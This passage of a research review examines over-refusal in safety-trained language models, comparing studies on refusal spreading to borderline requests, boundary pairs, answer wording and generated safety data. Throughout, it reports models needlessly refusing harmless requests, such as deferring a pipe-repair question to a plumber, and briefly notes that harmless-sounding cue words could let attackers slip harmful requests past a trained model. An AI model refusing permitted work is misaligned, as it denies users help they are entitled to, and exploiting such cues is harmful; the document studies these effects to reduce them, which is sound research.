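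Their explanation uses learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's response to another. Suppose a model gives each request a single refusal score s. Training on a harmful request x moves the weights along the gradient of s(x), which also changes the score of another request x′, in proportion to

K(x′, x) = ∇s(x′) · ∇s(x)

If K is large and positive, raising the refusal score of x also raises that of x′. If K is zero, a small training step on x leaves the score of x′ unchanged. A language model has a score for every possible next token, so K becomes a matrix. The change in the log-probabilities for x′ is approximately −η A K G, where G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the scores for x, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Lu and colleagues apply this formula only to the first token of the answer, which largely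 determines whether the model refuses.

They estimated the size of K for 25 requests of each kind. K was large between harmful and borderline requests in the base model and stayed fairly stable during refusal training. This supports their view that the similarity existed before safety training, although they didn't compare models with different pretraining.

The size of K is an imperfect measure of how far refusals will spread. It leaves out the sign, so it can't distinguish an update that encourages refusal of x′ from one that discourages it. Borderline requests also scored as more similar to ordinary requests than ordinary requests did to one another, so the measure may partly reflect how strongly a request responds to any weight change.

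Lu and colleagues tried to reduce the similarity with contrastive refinement, a training stage that comes before refusal training. They used 500 harmful and 250 borderline requests to train the model to give requests of the same kind similar activations at a middle layer, and requests of different kinds dissimilar ones. They froze the layers after that one. This stage needs labels but no written answers, and it took less than a minute.

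The paper's proof that separating the activations must reduce K has a gap. It shows that an average of two squared gradient lengths is at least as large as both the product it is meant to limit and the proposed limit, but it doesn't follow that the product is below the limit. Direct measurement is better evidence, and it found that K between harmful and borderline requests fell substantially after the contrastive stage.

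Over-refusal fell too. The table compares ordinary refusal training, the same training with the 250 borderline requests added as answered examples, and contrastive refinement followed by ordinary refusal training. The borderline requests came from *XSTest*, so the table omits results on that test.

| Model and training | OR-Bench hard prompts answered | OKTest prompts answered | Safe answers to harmful requests |
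|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 34% | 87% | 95% |
| with borderline examples | 53% | 85% | 95% |
| with contrastive refinement | 71% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 59% | 89% | 93% |
| with borderline examples | 59% | 87% | 91% |
| with contrastive refinement | 85% | 92% | 91% |

These are large improvements in over-refusal for a loss of one or two points in safety. They also support the idea that refusals spread because the two kinds of request are similar, since Lu and colleagues reduced the similarity first and then gave the models the same refusal training. But the comparison with answered borderline examples is uneven. Those 250 examples were mixed with 21,000 others, whereas the contrastive stage used the same requests in a separate round of training, where they had much more influence.

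The method also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 45% to 39%. A judge model rated the resulting model's answers better than those of the ordinarily trained model 46% of the time.

### Few directions for refusal, many exceptions

Together, these studies suggest that training on refusals generalizes more broadly than training on harmless examples. Refusal examples change the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up and extend to requests outside the training set. Helpful answers to borderline requests change the weights in many different directions, so teaching a model to answer one kind of request may do little to make it answer another.

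A simple calculation shows why equal numbers of the two might not balance. If n gradients each have length 1 and an average cosine of ρ with one another, their sum has length

√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

Suppose the cosine ρ is 0.5 for refusal examples and 0.02 for harmless ones. The summed gradient from 100 refusal examples then has a length of 71, compared with 17 for 100 harmless ones. Matching the refusal examples would take about 480 harmless ones. These cosines are invented, and the calculation covers only one training step. Gradients shrink as a model fits its examples, so the imbalance could change quickly.

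In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) looked for a similar asymmetry in activations. They gave models tasks such as translating a sentence or identifying its sentiment, sometimes on alarming text. For each task, they computed one direction for correct refusals and another for needless ones. They then measured how much of each group across tasks a single direction could capture.

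| Model | Correct refusals | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

All three models show the expected order, but the difference is large only for Llama. Part of that difference could be sampling error, because Llama needlessly refused fewer than 20 requests on most tasks.

Llama needlessly refused 37% of translation requests and 24% of requests to pick out keywords, but only 1.6% of requests to label parts of speech. How often an alarming phrase leads to refusal can therefore depend heavily on the task. A developer who tests a repaired model only on direct questions could miss needless refusals in translation.

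Refusal itself may still work in much the same way in all these cases. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety-refusal direction from their models' activations, needless refusals fell almost to zero, but refusals of harmful requests also collapsed. Maskey and colleagues found that removing a general refusal direction cut needless refusals from 55% to 25% and correct ones from 65% to 20%. A method that adjusted activations separately for each task eliminated needless refusals, but correct refusals still fell to 30%. The cases therefore seem to differ mainly in which harmless requests trigger a refusal, and a repair can't weaken refusal in general to remove the needless refusals without losing many correct ones too.

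The concentrated gradients of refusal examples were measured, but the need for more numerous or more varied harmless examples is only inferred from them, because a count of gradient directions can't be converted into a count of labels. The helpful answers that produced the scattered gradients also differed in wording, which could account for some of the scatter. GOAL and contrastive refinement started from undamaged chat models and base models, and a damaged model might still have some of the exceptions it originally learned.

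Xue and colleagues' experiment on the uncensored Llama-3 is the closest to a direct test on a damaged model. Their refusal set probably had about 250 examples, since they derived 248 harmless versions from it. Training on those refusals and the 22,000 Alpaca examples reduced compliance with HEx-PHI's harmful requests from 84.6% to zero. But the trained model also refused nearly all of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts, even though harmless examples outnumbered refusals in its training data by almost 90 to 1.

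## Which harmless examples keep the boundary in place

Ordinary harmless examples do little to keep refusal from spreading to borderline requests. Lu and colleagues gave their three base models 20 Alpaca examples for every refusal example, and all three still refused more than 20% of borderline requests. Other researchers have therefore looked for harmless examples that prevent more overrefusal per label. They have rewritten harmful requests to remove the harm, paired harmful and harmless requests on the same subject, selected requests by their position in a model's activations, and collected harmless requests that existing models refuse.

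### Harmless versions of the refusal examples

Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless versions of their harmful training requests. The harmless versions kept the innocent wording that can trigger refusals. The table shows the share of requests that two uncensored models refused. The separation, d′, is calculated from the first two columns. The Koala requests are ordinary dialogue.

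| Model and harmless examples | HEx-PHI (harmful) | OR-Bench hard (harmless) | Koala (harmless) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 15.5% | 16.8% | 5.0% | −0.1 |
| with 22,000 Alpaca examples | 100% | 99.9% | 57.2% | 0.1 |
| with 248 matched examples | 97.9% | 59.2% | 21.1% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 12.1% | 10.4% | 3.3% | 0.1 |
| with Alpaca examples | 99.7% | 99.6% | 43.3% | 0.1 |
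| with matched examples | 96.4% | 51.6% | 15.0% | 1.8 |

Before training, both models refused harmful and borderline requests at about the same low rate. After training with Alpaca, they refused nearly all of both. Rates so close to 100% give a poor estimate of d′, but there is no sign that the models had learned to tell the two apart. After training with the matched examples, the models could distinguish them, but complied with 2% to 4% of the harmful requests.

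The repair was still far from precise, as both models refused far more of OR-Bench's hard prompts after training than before. On JailbreakBench's 100 harmless requests, Llama-3's refusals rose from 10% to 56% and Qwen's from 6% to 75%. These results contradict Xue and colleagues' claim that their method brings over-refusal below the level of the untrained model. The claim holds for only a few results with other training methods, such as Llama-2's refusals on JailbreakBench, which fell from 56% to 39%.

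The main comparison changes both the number and the kind of harmless examples, and no run used 248 Alpaca examples. Another experiment comes closer to isolating similarity. Xue and colleagues trained Llama-3 on looser paraphrases of the matched requests. Koala refusals rose from 21% to 55% when the paraphrases could drop one element of the original request, and to 60% when they could drop several. Compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 harmful requests, fell from 8.0% to about 4%.

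Combining the two tests gives a d′ of 2.2 for the close matches, 1.7 and 1.5 for the looser ones, and 2.0 for Alpaca. So on ordinary dialogue, 248 close matches separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as 22,000 general examples. They separated them clearly better only when the requests were borderline.

Rewriting a request can also add new clues that it is harmless. The harmless version of the request about breaking into a filing cabinet asks how to open it "legally and securely". A model trained on many such examples could learn that those words make a request acceptable, which an attacker could easily exploit. A developer can check for this by adding the same words to harmful test requests and seeing whether the model still refuses them.

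### Boundary pairs within one subject

Some products need a model to refuse some requests about a subject and answer others. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B refuse propaganda and targeted political persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. The model initially refused only 9.5% of the requests it was supposed to decline, so they were adding a new policy rather than restoring an old one.

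The harmful requests came from dividing politics into subtopics and writing requests in the voices of 38 political personas. Qwen was instructed to decline them, and the classifier WildGuard checked its refusals. With one attempt per request, 8,009 requests (20%) had no acceptable refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced that number to 79. In some versions of the data, the gaps were filled with general refusals taken from other requests.

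The data sets were large by the standards of repair:

| Data | Examples |
|---|---|
| Refusals, one attempt | 32,405 |
| Refusals, one attempt plus borrowed refusals | 40,293 |
| Refusals, repeated attempts | 40,401 |
| Refusals, repeated attempts plus borrowed refusals | 40,293 |
| Harmful halves of boundary pairs, with refusals | 36,883 |
| Harmless halves of boundary pairs | 4,986 |
| The same, rebuilt with checked answers | 5,000 |
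| General harmless requests, answers from another source | 5,000 |
| General harmless requests, Qwen's own answers | 4,954 |
| Harmless requests with alarming words | 11,955 |
| Test pairs | 1,539 of each kind |

Four training passes through the 40,401 refusals raised the refusal rate for political persuasion requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. Although the training covered only politics, the average rate of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But refusal of *XSTest*'s safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%, which means that much of the apparent safety came from refusing far more prompts of all kinds.

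Boundary pairs made the model more selective. In one published pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency enforced the policy maliciously. López-Ávila and colleagues added only the harmless halves to the training data, then tested the models on new pairs. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the models' refusal rates on those new pairs.

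| Model and training | Harmful half refused | Harmless half refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 4 passes | 91.9% | 32.9% | 1.84 | −0.48 |
| with boundary examples | 87.7% | 4.2% | 2.89 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 passes | 90.6% | 53.0% | 1.24 | −0.70 |
| with boundary examples | 87.8% | 4.6% | 2.85 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, 12 passes | 85.3% | 82.0% | 0.13 | −0.98 |
| with boundary examples | 81.0% | 28.7% | 1.44 | −0.16 |

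In the four-pass comparison, Qwen refused fewer harmful requests because the threshold rose. Separation also rose, by 1.05, with a margin of error of about 0.2. If only the threshold had moved, lowering refusal of the harmless halves to 4.2% would have lowered refusal of the harmful halves to 54%. It fell only to 87.7%, so the model had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

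The effect was starker in DeepSeek-R1. Without the boundary examples, it refused the harmful and harmless requests in the pairs at almost the same rate, so it had learned to avoid politics rather than persuasion. A developer who tested only harmful political requests would have seen an 85% refusal rate and thought the training had worked.

The 12-pass runs already included 5,000 general harmless examples, but Qwen still refused 53% of the harmless halves. Adding about 5,000 boundary examples reduced this to 4.6%. Qwen's refusals on *XSTest* stayed at 13.2%, and DeepSeek's rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. The boundary examples therefore taught the models which political requests to refuse, but did not help with borderline requests on other subjects.

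These results are strong evidence that on-topic harmless examples help, but weaker evidence that pairing them with harmful ones does. López-Ávila and colleagues didn't try 5,000 political questions that had no harmful counterpart, which might have worked just as well. In both pairs they print, the harmless half is a question and the harmful half is an instruction to argue for something. A model could learn that difference in form and then refuse an instruction to write a neutral summary. The test pairs came from the same generator, so they might not reveal this mistake.

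The experiment always used about 5,000 boundary examples, so it also can't show how few would have been enough. The training method may have made each example more effective, because it trained the model to match the original model's next-token probabilities on harmless examples, as SafeGrad does. Changing the random seed changed the refusal rate on the harmless halves by up to 6.5 points, much less than the 29-to-53-point improvements in the table.

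To reduce over-refusal outside politics, López-Ávila and colleagues built a separate set of harmless requests with alarming words, such as "shoot" in a question about competitive games. They generated 12,175 requests and discarded 157 that WildGuard classified as harmful and 63 that the model refused to answer. Adding this set sharply reduced refusals on *XSTest*. However, the set's 18 types of request include all ten from *XSTest*, so part of the gain may come from training on the same types of request as the test. The effect on safety is unclear, because harmful compliance fell compared with training on refusals alone according to the main text, but rose from near zero according to a figure caption.

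### Selection by position in activation space

If harmful and harmless requests occupy different regions of a model's activation space, a developer could look for useful examples between those regions. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a selection method called RASS on this idea in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*.

They began with a large pool of machine-written harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. For each language, they collected 120 that several models tended to refuse. They averaged the activations of these requests, subtracted the average for harmful requests, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction v. All the activations were first reduced to a few dimensions. Each new candidate x then received the score

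score(x) = (h(x) − h_harm) · v / ‖h(x) − h_harm‖

where h(x) is the candidate's activation and h_harm is a harmful reference point. The score is the cosine of the angle between v and the line from the reference point to the candidate. Computing it takes one pass through the model, whereas testing for refusal directly means generating a full answer and having a judge read it.

The formula measures how closely a request's direction from the harmful reference point matches v, but it ignores distance, so a high score doesn't mean that the request is close to the boundary. For example, if v points along the first axis and the reference point is at zero, candidates at (1, 0) and (10, 0) both score 1, although one may lie near the boundary and the other far inside the harmless region.

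In English, the method found requests that some models refuse. Llama-2-7B refused 6% of the unselected pool and 61% of the selected requests. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, the two rates were close, at 1.6% and 2.1%. Llama-2-7B refused only 1% of the selected requests in Italian.

Training on the selected requests helped very little. Pan and colleagues used 2,400 of them for preference training and compared the result with training on random requests from the pool. Llama-2 refused 76.5% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts before training, 75.1% after training on random requests, and 73.8% after training on selected ones. For Qwen2.5, the rates were 52.3%, 50.8% and 49.5%. The advantage over random selection was 1.3 points on both models, which could be due to chance. The comparison also omits compliance with harmful requests, so even the total reduction might only reflect a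 shift in the refusal threshold.

The design of the preference pairs is one likely reason for the weak effect. The preferred answer came from GPT-4o and the rejected one from the model itself, whether or not it had refused. On the new benchmark that Pan and colleagues selected with RASS, Llama-2 refused 33% of requests and Qwen2.5 refused 25%. If the training requests were similar, most pairs compared two helpful answers and taught the model little about refusing. Keeping only the requests that the model refused would be a simple improvement, though it would save less computation.

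### Requests that existing models refuse

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) selected requests by testing them on existing models. A language model used the people, objects and ideas in a harmful request to write a harmless request that sounded dangerous. A second model judged whether the new request was harmless, and the first revised it in response. The request stayed in the collection only if at least one of several other models refused it and it passed a final check for harmlessness.

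This produced about 15,000 training requests and 1,100 test requests in 44 categories. Many models wrongly refuse many of these requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 48% of the test requests, compared with 9% of XSTest's safe prompts and 3.5% of a random sample from OR-Bench.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained base models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from *FalseReject*. Adding the *FalseReject* examples raised the share of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts that were at least partly answered from 45% to 65% for Llama-3-8B and from 53% to 77% for Qwen2.5-7B. Safety on SORRY-Bench also rose slightly, from 94.7% to 95.6% for Llama and from 91.8% to 94.7% for Qwen. On the researchers' own test set, both models answered about 99% of requests at least partly.

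These are large gains for 1,300 examples, but the scoring favors the style of answer the model learns from them. The answers in *FalseReject* separate a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one, help with the safe reading, and urge caution about the unsafe one. The scoring counts this partial help as a success on both harmless and harmful requests, so a model that answered every request this way would get a perfect score on both, even if it couldn't tell the two kinds of request apart.

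After training on general reasoning examples alone, Llama-3-8B responded safely to only 17% of AdvBench's harmful requests. Adding 1,300 *FalseReject* examples raised this to 100%, although every added request was supposedly harmless and the answers were written to avoid outright refusal. The model must have learned caution from the answers rather than from requests labeled harmful. In a separate test with several jailbreaks, the *FalseReject* examples didn't make the non-reasoning models easier to attack.

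Keeping harmless requests that models refuse also preserves the examples on which a model most needs correction. Gupta and colleagues' selection procedure removed such examples. To collect harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, paired with the model's own helpful answers, they sampled four answers to each prompt and discarded the prompt if all four were refusals. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time on average. If every prompt had carried that risk, only about one in a thousand would have produced four refusals, but 9% did, so the refusals were concentrated in certain prompts. The discarded 9% accounted for about half of all refusals. Keeping those prompts would have required helpful answers from a person or another model.

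### Gains per example

The table compares the gains from adding particular harmless examples to otherwise similar training. The results from Lu and colleagues are for adding *XSTest* prompts with answers, without their separate contrastive stage.

| Harmless examples added | Number | Fall in refusal of harmless test requests | Fall per 100 examples | Effect on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
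| Lu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 250 | 19 points | 7.6 | no change in safe answers |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 250 | 0 points | 0 | 2 points fewer safe answers |
| Gupta and colleagues, 8B, hardest prompts | 1,194 | 35 points | 2.9 | 3 points more compliance |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 1,300 | 20 points | 1.5 | 1 point more safe answers |
| López-Ávila and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, 4 passes | 4,986 | 29 points | 0.6 | 4 points fewer refusals |
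| Pan and colleagues, Llama-2 | 2,400 | 3 points | 0.1 | not reported |

The rates per 100 examples are only a rough guide, because the tests differ and the first examples in a set probably help more than the last. López-Ávila and colleagues' rate may be low only because they used more examples than they needed. The two results from Lu and colleagues also show that the value of the same 250 examples can vary a lot from model to model.

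Gains were most consistent when the added examples resembled the requests the model was wrongly refusing. Gupta and colleagues trained and tested on jailbreak-like prompts, and López-Ávila and colleagues trained and tested on political pairs. A developer should therefore start with the borderline requests their users are likely to make. A general collection such as *FalseReject* can supplement them, especially before any user complaints come in.

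### How many harmless examples per refusal

The ratio of harmless examples to refusals predicts over-refusal poorly. Xue and colleagues' Alpaca run had almost 90 harmless examples per refusal and failed on borderline requests. López-Ávila and colleagues used more than six refusals for every boundary example, but their model refused only 4% of the harmless requests in new pairs. Over-refusal seems to depend on how many harmless examples are close enough to the refusals to compete with them.

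Signal detection theory suggests what the ratio can change. Suppose a model's scores for harmful and borderline requests follow bell curves of equal width, and training puts the threshold where it causes the fewest errors on the training mix. With n_b borderline and n_h harmful examples, the threshold is then

c = ln(n_b / n_h) / d′

The table shows the resulting refusal rates for a separation of 2.

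| Borderline examples per harmful one | c | Harmful refused | Borderline refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 91% | 26% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.69 | 62% | 5% |

Changing the ratio of harmless to harmful examples reduces either over-refusal or compliance with harmful requests while increasing the other, but it leaves the separation (d′) at 2. Getting both errors below 5% would require a d′ of at least 3.3, so the examples would have to teach the model a better distinction. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the formula explains why repeating the same harmless examples may reduce over-refusal with a large loss of safety, while adding new, informative ones can reduce it with a smaller loss.

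The evidence on ratios loosely supports this. *DataRx* found that a larger share of safety data generally leads to more over-refusal. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, adding one jailbreak-like harmless prompt for each harmful one raised the 8B model's threshold by 0.7 and its separation by 0.6. But the model still refused 49% of jailbreak-like harmless prompts, compared with 22% before any training, so a one-to-one ratio was not enough. Gupta and colleagues didn't try two or four harmless prompts per harmful one, and none of these studies varied the number of closely matched examples while holding the refusals fixed.

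The influence of examples depends on their weight in training as well as their number. In Xue and colleagues' training formula, setting α to 0.2 gives each harmless example four times the weight of a refusal. Length can also matter. If training averages the loss over every token, 100 helpful answers of 300 tokens have ten times the weight of 100 refusals of 30 tokens. Two studies that both report a one-to-one ratio may therefore have weighted harmless examples and refusals very differently.

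A reasonable starting point is one closely matched harmless example per refusal, with ordinary examples added separately to protect the model's general abilities. If the repaired model still refuses too many borderline requests, the developer should calculate d′ before changing the mix, to see how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If it separates them well but its threshold for refusing is too low, the developer should give more weight to the harmless examples already collected, and if it separates them poorly, add new ones chosen from the requests it gets wrong.

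### Who decides a disputed label

People are more likely to disagree about an example's label the closer it is to the boundary. Neuwinger and colleagues' experts were judging this kind of request, and they rejected about a third of the harmless labels they checked. If a developer labels a disputed request harmless and trains the model to answer it, some reviewers will later count that answer as a safety failure.

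*PluriHarms* (2026) measured such disagreement by collecting 15,000 ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts chosen to divide opinion. People rated prompts that involved imminent risks or tangible harm as more harmful. Some of the disagreement varied systematically with raters' traits, such as education and experience of toxic content, and with how those traits interacted with the subject of the prompt. Taking the individual rater into account significantly improved predictions of that person's ratings.

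An annotator's background can also affect how they judge answers. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of Llama 2, a model explained that someone named Tanaka had never visited Lebanon because he was too busy working as a ninja. An annotator with an East Asian background marked the answer as harmful, but a North African annotator did not. Annotators disagreed on only 6% of labels, but a small set of borderline examples could contain many such disagreements.

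A majority vote hides disagreement among reviewers without resolving it. Suppose 60% of qualified reviewers would call a request harmless. A panel of three chosen at random would still have a 35% chance of labeling it harmful. Requiring all three to agree would leave the request without a label 72% of the time. This avoids many doubtful labels, but it also removes many of the requests near the boundary from the training data. A larger panel would estimate the share of reviewers more precisely, but it still couldn't determine whether the product should answer.

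Language models often decide which requests count as harmless. Xue and colleagues accepted a rewritten request as harmless if GPT-4o answered it, so their labels reflect GPT-4o's refusal boundary. Zhang, Xu and colleagues told their judging model to lean toward "safe" in ambiguous cases. One example they gave their models of a good harmless request was a question about the most lethal pressure points in the human body. That label might seem obvious to a martial arts teacher but wrong to a safety reviewer. Three human annotators checked each request in the *FalseReject* test set, but none checked the 15,000 training requests.

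An off-the-shelf classifier can also lack a category that a product needs. López-Ávila and colleagues note that Llama-Guard's elections category covers false information about how voting works but not political persuasion, so it can't correctly label their pairs, which follow a policy it wasn't designed for. They call the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate information "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth", and argue that such policies should be transparent and accountable. A public information service might reasonably refuse to write an argument for disbanding Pakistan's army, the harmful half of another of their pairs, but a debating coach's assistant should probably write it.

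Whoever is responsible for the product's policy should decide the label, with advice from subject experts and people whom a wrong answer or a needless refusal would affect. Reviewers can then judge whether a request falls under the written policy, which is a narrower question than whether it is harmful. Boundary pairs help with writing that policy because the author has to identify what makes one request acceptable and the other not. If reviewers still disagree about a pair after reading the policy, the policy probably needs another sentence, and the pair should stay out of the training data until the policy has one.

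## How the answers in the examples should be written

Training on the same harmful requests with the same labels can produce different refusal boundaries, because the model learns from the written answers, not the labels. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) measured this effect by changing only the answers to a fixed set of requests.

### The stock sentence and the reason

Kim and Kim trained base models on 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and 1,024 general examples from Alpaca. Most refusals in the safety dataset open with a stock sentence, such as an apology for being unable to help, and then give a reason. A language model rewrote all 256 answers in this form. It then produced versions with the stock sentence moved, removed or used alone, and versions with more or less specific reasons. For a request about making counterfeit money, the specific reason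 is that counterfeiting is illegal, and the general one is that "this kind of behavior" is illegal.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. MaliciousInstruct is another set of plainly harmful requests. The separation, d′, is calculated from the AdvBench and XSTest columns.

| Safety answers | AdvBench, complied | MaliciousInstruct, complied | *XSTest* safe prompts, answered | OKTest, answered | d′ |
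|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% | 1.8 |
| Stock sentence in the middle | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% | 2.1 |
| Stock sentence at the end | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% | 2.3 |
| Stock sentence only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% | 1.8 |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% | 2.6 |
| General reason only | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% | 2.3 |
| Specific reason only | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% | 2.6 |

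Removing the stock sentence raised the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered from 39% to 71%, and naming the requested act raised it to 80%. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at most four percentage points. Removing the sentence made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If it had only made the model more likely to answer every prompt, compliance on AdvBench would have reached about 11%, but it stayed at 2%.

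The other three models in the main experiment followed the same pattern. With both parts, they answered 37% to 49% of the safe prompts, and with the reason alone, they answered 65% to 75%. On four harder safety tests, Llama's average harmful compliance was 21% with both parts and 20% with the reason alone.

Strict scoring may account for some of the gap. On harmless prompts, the judge counted any apology or warning as a refusal, even if useful help followed. One model apologized for not having a body to shoot a soccer goal with, then gave shooting tips. Training on apologies probably makes such answers more common. The reason-only model scored 81% under a more lenient judge instead of 71%, but Kim and Kim don't give the lenient figure for the model trained on both parts.

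Kim and Kim's experiment used base models learning to refuse, and a damaged model may respond differently because it has already learned to open refusals with an apology. The results are still relevant to Zhang and colleagues' claim that wording hardly matters in a one-example repair. Wording hardly affected harmful compliance in Kim and Kim's experiment either, but it made a large difference on borderline requests, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test.

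### Why a fixed opening spreads

Reasons are longer than stock refusals, so Kim and Kim checked whether length explained the result. They cut each reason to its first sentence, which made it about as long as a stock refusal. After training on these shortened reasons, Llama answered 74% of the safe prompts, compared with 48% after training on stock refusals, so length wasn't the cause.

They also put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason. The phrase has nothing to do with refusing, yet the share of safe prompts answered fell from 71% to 44%. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with the phrase thanked them and told them to call a plumber, while the model trained on reasons alone explained how to use epoxy putty. Much of the harm seems to come from giving every safety answer the same opening, whatever that opening says.

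A fixed opening lets the model's first token determine whether it refuses. Kim and Kim measured this with the entropy of the first token, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. On AdvBench, entropy was 0.04 for the model trained on both parts, meaning its first token was almost certain. It was 1.11 for the reason-only model, about the same as a choice among three equally likely tokens. Once a model has begun with an apology, it will probably refuse, so one alarming word in the request may be enough to trigger a refusal.

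Varying the apology works less reliably than removing it. With 15 different refusal sentences, Llama answered 55% of the safe prompts, up from 39%, but Gemma-2-9B stayed at 44%. Mistral-7B complied with 10% of AdvBench's harmful requests, up from 1%.

In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock sentence only to the roughly 51 training answers whose requests contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". Llama then answered 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", down from 88%. They conclude that the sentence ties refusal to particular words and leaves other subjects largely unaffected. The results for "money" don't fit this conclusion well. Llama answered 60% of harmless money requests after training on reasons alone, but only 42% when the stock sentence was added for any of the other four words, and 36% when it was added for "money" itself. With 50 test requests per word, 42% and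 36% differ by only three requests.

### How the answers change the effect of more data

Kim and Kim repeated the comparison with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. The table shows the change in the share of safe *XSTest* prompts answered between the smallest and largest sets.

| Model | Stock sentence only | Both parts | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 16% | 39% → 35% | 71% → 70% |
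| Mistral-7B | 56% → 41% | 49% → 43% | 75% → 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% → 40% | 44% → 42% | 68% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% → 20% | 37% → 34% | 65% → 54% |

Adding 1,792 stock refusals to Llama's training data lowered its compliance on AdvBench from 3% to 1%, but the model also stopped answering a third of the safe prompts. Adding the same number of refusals that gave reasons lowered compliance on MaliciousInstruct from 6% to zero and barely reduced compliance on safe prompts. That reduction was larger for Gemma (8 points) and Qwen (11 points).

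The general examples apparently stayed at 1,024 throughout, so safety data grew from a fifth of the training mix to two-thirds. Some of the decline could come from that shift rather than from the number of refusals. But the mix shifted equally for all three kinds of answer, and the losses on Llama ranged from 1 to 32 points. A curve of over-refusal against the number of refusal examples therefore applies only to refusals written in a similar way.

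### Who writes the answers

Answers to harmless requests also affect the boundary, and a model's own answers may preserve it better than answers from another source. López-Ávila and colleagues tested this in their work on political persuasion, using two versions of a dataset of about 5,000 general harmless requests. One version kept the original answers, which another model had written. In the other, Qwen3-8B answered the requests itself, and a classifier checked that it hadn't refused.

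The model refused 15.2% of *XSTest*'s safe prompts when trained on the outside answers and 5.2% when trained on its own checked answers. In a second pair of runs with a different set of refusals, the rate fell from 25.2% to 4.4%. Unsafe answers to harmful requests rose modestly. The two versions shared nearly all their requests but differed in both the source of the answers and the checking, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

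The training method may explain this. On harmless examples, it trained the model to match the original model's next-token probabilities, so the written answer determined only the contexts in which the two models had to agree. Qwen3-8B reasons before it answers and may turn toward refusal partway through. Its own text probably includes more of the points where this can happen than another model's text does.

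ThinkSafe, the method that López-Ávila and colleagues adapted, also has the model write its own refusals. They report that in ThinkSafe's published results, Qwen3-8B had a 1.2% over-refusal rate on *XSTest* and gave unsafe answers to an average of 5.6% of harmful requests across three test sets, down from about 26%. They haven't confirmed that those tests used the same prompts and settings as their own.

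### Safety data that the model generates

A model can also write the requests. Fang and colleagues call their version generative replay, a term from research on how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. In that research, a model generates imitations of its old training data instead of storing the data, and trains on the imitations along with the new material.

The method tells the model that it once refused a request on some subject, such as theft, and asks it to repeat that request. It also supplies the first few words of the reply for the model to continue. Doing this 512 times for each of 38 subjects produces 19,456 requests. Automatic filters then remove near-duplicates, off-topic requests, and text that looks trivial or garbled.

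The model answers the remaining requests, and WildGuard flags the unsafe answers. The model then answers those requests again with an instruction to refuse, and the new answers replace the unsafe ones. The process takes about 13 minutes on one H100, a processor common in AI data centers, and nobody has to write or label any examples.

Most of the benefit came from the requests the model had answered badly. When Fang and colleagues dropped those requests, Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 5.0% of test requests after fine-tuning, compared with 0.6% when they kept them with corrected answers. But more generated data wasn't always better. When Llama-3 was fine-tuned on arithmetic word problems, raising the generated data's share of the mix from 10% to 30% increased the model's rate of harmful answers on one jailbreak test from 0.9% to 8.1%.

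Automatic labeling removes the cost of human labels, but it makes the boundary depend on the classifier. One generated request was for a vivid murder scene in a crime novel, and Llama-3 agreed to write it. Fang and colleagues present this as a safety failure, although many novelists would call the request ordinary. Correcting such answers could teach a model to refuse fiction, but Fang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal.

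A developer could have people review only the flagged answers. These make up less than 10% of the generated data, so there would usually be fewer than 2,000 to check. Reviewers would only have to decide whether each request deserved a refusal, which is quicker than writing an answer.

Fang and colleagues used the method to preserve refusal during fine-tuning. To repair a damaged model, a developer who still has a copy of the original could use it to generate the data. If the developer has only the damaged model, the correction step depends on whether that model still refuses when told to, and a badly damaged one may not.

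### Partial answers

The answers so far either refuse a request or grant it in full. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes OpenAI's safe-completion training, which adds a middle option. OpenAI gives the example of two requests for the same details of a circuit for igniting fireworks material. Its earlier model o3, which had learned to either refuse or comply, answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

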